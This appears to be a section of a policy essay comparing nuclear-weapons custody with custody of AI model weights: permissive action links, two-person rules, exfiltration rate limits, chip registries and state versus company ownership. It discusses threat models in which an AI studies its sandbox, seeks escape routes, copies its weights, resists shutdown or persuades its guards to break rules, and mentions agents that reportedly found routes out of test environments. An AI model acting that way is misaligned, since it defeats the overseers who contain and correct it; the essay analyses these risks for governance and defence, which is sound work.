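| Nuclear custody | AI system |
|---|---|
| Warhead | Weights |
| Guarded store | Inference host |
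| Coded lock | Dispatch rules and withheld credentials |
| Headquarters that holds the code | Whoever can change the rules or approve exceptions |
| Custodian separate from the user | A developer that keeps the weights while a customer runs the sandbox |
| Receipts and inspections | Logs and outside audits |

The main flaw in this comparison is that a harness is a separate program from the model, so a thief can take the weights without it. Engineers build a permissive action link deep inside the weapon, so the lock stays with the weapon even if someone steals it.

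Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the closest thing to a lock inside the weights, but someone who steals the weights can undo that training. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest putting a lock in the hardware instead. An AI chip would need a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals to keep working, and could shut itself down if someone tampered with it or moved it to a forbidden country. Stolen weights would be useless on a chip without a current signature, but they would still run on chips that lack the feature. Hendrycks and colleagues say such measures aren't meant to provide perfect security.

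*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Jason Matheny, a former White House official, as saying that the United States needs to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that it would want its competitors to use too. The United States shared its lock technology with the Soviet Union for that reason. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for AI that stays attached to the weights wherever they go.

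### What carries over

The most useful idea to borrow is separating possession of a weapon from permission to arm it. As late as 1969, state National Guard units operated more than half of the active air-defence sites in the continental United States, including sites with nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. The Guard units could operate the missiles but couldn't legally have custody of the warheads, so a small federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed them.

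An AI operator can do the same by letting an agent prepare a payment, a software release or an order for laboratory materials while another system holds the credential needed to complete it. The Nike Hercules detachment made sure that the decision came from someone with the authority to make it, but didn't judge whether the decision was wise. Controlling the credential doesn't establish whether an action is wise either.

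Requiring two people makes sense for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as copying the weights, adding a destination to an allowlist or turning off safeguards for a test. But the two have to be independent. The ship's captain who was also the AEC's custodian satisfied the rule only on paper, and so would two engineers who report to the same manager if that manager has a deadline to meet. One of the two should belong to a group that gains nothing from quick approval.

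The comparison also holds for record-keeping. A nuclear custodian signs for each weapon, and inspectors compare the paperwork with the weapons in storage. An AI company can record who has access to the weights, which harness is running them and who approved each change to the harness's rules. After Minot, investigators could check the records by counting missiles. AI operators may have only the logs, so the agent must have no way to alter them.

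### A warhead doesn't look for a way out

All four of Wiesner's aims concern people. The designer of a bomb's lock has to consider thieves, rebels and unstable officers, but not whether the bomb is studying the lock, as a superintelligent AI might study its sandbox.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this difference central in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" because it can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He expects a superintelligence to be able to do all three. Building one would then amount to giving a weapon control of itself. He wants Britain to prohibit building one and then work towards a worldwide ban.

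The difference matters little when the threat is a thief or a careless employee, because guards, access lists and inspections work against people whatever is being protected. It matters a great deal when the threat is the AI itself, since warhead storage has never had to hold something that looks for ways out, as OpenAI's agents did for weeks in their test environment, finding new routes. The two-person rule is also weaker for an AI, which, unlike a warhead, can give its guards reasons to break the rule.

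Browne's argument shows that nuclear methods aren't enough for a superintelligence, but he goes further and says that people would have no means of controlling one. Each of the abilities he lists depends on equipment that somebody could guard. An AI needs access to its weights and other hardware to copy itself, and a great deal of computing power to improve itself through training. To resist a shutdown, it has to interfere with the people or machines that control its power supply. None of the 2026 incidents showed an AI copying its own weights to another machine. It is still uncertain whether any guard could hold against a superintelligence, for the reasons given in the escape argument, and the nuclear record contains no evidence on this question.

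### A copy leaves the original in place

Moving a warhead takes vehicles and trained people, and it leaves one fewer in the store. Model weights are data, so they can be copied over a network while the original stays where it was. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second can send that in a little over 13 minutes.

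Counting the stock can't reveal that someone has copied a set of weights, because the original is still there. At Minot, anyone who had counted the warheads in the store would have found six missing. An operator guarding weights has to detect the copying while it happens or find it later in the access logs.

Weights are more like a secret weapon design than a weapon in that a thief can copy them and leave the owner with the originals. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb during the 1940s, and the Americans still had theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues use this comparison when they class weights as sensitive information, like nuclear weapon designs. But the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium before it could use what Fuchs had supplied, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only enough suitable hardware, which is on sale.

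Operators can slow copying by limiting how fast the inference host sends data out. If it could send only a million bits per second, the same terabyte would take about 93 days to leave, which gives the operator time to notice. At about five bytes per token, that limit allows 25,000 tokens per second, enough for 500 users at 50 tokens per second each. A company that serves millions of people needs a far higher limit, so this method suits a superintelligence with few users better than a popular product.

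Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to protect weights from the most capable states, because that would take years and exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They aim to keep weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and worry most about a public release, which nobody can reverse. A custodian who accepts that a rival government may obtain a copy has given up exclusive possession, which nuclear custodians have always insisted on. This difference weakens the analogy more than any other, because many nuclear controls assume that a weapon can be in only one place.

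### A warhead stays in storage

The United States hasn't used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A warhead normally stays locked, and its owner loses nothing by leaving it that way, since a state keeps warheads mainly to avoid having to use them. But an AI agent is useful only if it's allowed to act, which it often does thousands of times a day.

Nuclear crews can follow slow procedures such as the two-person rule partly because they almost never have to complete them. If an AI agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a day and two people each spend 30 seconds reviewing every call, the reviews take nearly 17 hours of work. Most operators would stop reviewing within a week or approve calls without reading them.

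The AEC's civilian custody of nuclear bombs lasted while the military could wait for the bombs to arrive, but it became untenable as the permitted delay fell to minutes. AI agents work in seconds, so a custodian who had to approve each action would be under far more pressure to give up control.

A wrong refusal usually does less harm when it comes from an AI agent than from a nuclear force. If a nuclear force fails to respond to a valid order, its country may lose a war, whereas an agent that wrongly refuses to send an invoice causes a short delay. An AI operator can therefore set the harness to refuse by default whenever a check fails or an approval doesn't arrive. The obstacle to doing this is mostly commercial, and it grows as customers put agents in charge of urgent work such as running a hospital's systems or defending a network.

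Because of this difference, operators can't copy nuclear approval procedures for everyday tool calls, but the procedures still suit actions that an agent rarely needs. An operator could make a superintelligence safer by keeping it in something like storage, switching it on for a single question and then off again, but that would waste most of its value.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Nuclear controls rely on the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large facilities, and inspectors can weigh the product. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and designs its inspections to detect a loss of that size.

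Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips in the same way. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, aided by tamper-evident cameras, and would confirm that old chips had been disposed of so that nobody could quietly resell them. Chips could also report which country they are in by timing signals from several known points. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the focus on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to build a model and its scores on standard tests.

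AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the production of advanced chips, but smugglers have already moved many chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability.

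Klyman and Piliero take a position between these two. They agree that both technologies need finite physical inputs, and that governments could use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models. But they think that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop its spread. They also point out that nuclear inspectors can look for activities with no peaceful purpose, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade. AI has no such marker, because the same model that helps chemists design a medicine might help someone make a nerve agent.

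How much counting chips could help contain a superintelligence depends on how many chips it needs to run. Suppose the world has 5 million advanced chips and a registry tracks 99% of them, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips could run about 780 copies of an AI that needs 64 chips per copy, but not even one copy of an AI that needs 100,000. Better algorithms would lower the requirement over time, so chip controls are more convincing as a way to gain time than as permanent custody.

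The critique from AI Frontiers also argues that even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This difference affects when custody should begin. Everyone knows to guard nuclear weapons from the first one onwards, but a developer may learn that a model is dangerous only by testing it, after many employees have had access to the weights for months. To be safe, strict custody would have to start before anyone knew that the model needed it. The critique acknowledges that a superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage all at once, as the first bomb did, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

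### Companies as custodians

Both sides in the American custody dispute belonged to the same government, and the president could settle it with an order. Private companies, however, hold most of the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that if the people building AI believe it could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the state should own and control it as it does those weapons. He sees no prospect of companies and countries restraining themselves while each fears that someone less careful will win the race. He admits that he has no tidy policy to offer, and floats the idea, which he calls outlandish, of the European Union buying Anthropic. He also recalls that the 1946 American proposal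 to put atomic energy under international control failed almost at once. He grants that AI lacks the high, visible barriers that made nuclear weapons hard to build, but thinks this makes the matter more urgent.

Daalder is right that ownership affects incentives. A government that owns a model doesn't need to sell access to it, so it could accept slower work and stricter limits. It could also bring in companies without giving up ownership. From 1949 to 1993, for example, an AT&T subsidiary ran Sandia, the government laboratory that developed permissive action links.

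But state ownership didn't make the United States cautious about how many weapons it built. The AEC had the nuclear material for 13 bombs in 1947, and by 1961 the country had about 18,000 weapons. Governments also make the same kinds of mistakes as companies. In Anthropic's case, a configuration error had left the connection open, though Daalder describes the models as having broken out of a sealed environment. The closest nuclear parallel is the mistake at Minot, where the US Air Force had custody.

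Critics of the analogy would regulate how people use AI instead of who holds it. AI Frontiers favours standards bodies like those that govern aviation, medicines and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero suggest agreements on conduct, like the US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between ships, and risk assessments before companies deploy advanced systems. These proposals suit a technology that thousands of organisations already use, but they depend on somebody being able to correct mistakes afterwards. If an AI might escape permanently, Daalder's case for strict control beforehand is stronger, whether the custodian is a government or a company.

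Who owns an AI has less effect on whether a sandbox can contain it than on whether anyone is willing to keep the sandbox closed. A government that bought Anthropic would take over its weights, its harnesses and any flaws in them, but it would not control other companies' models or copies that people had already downloaded.
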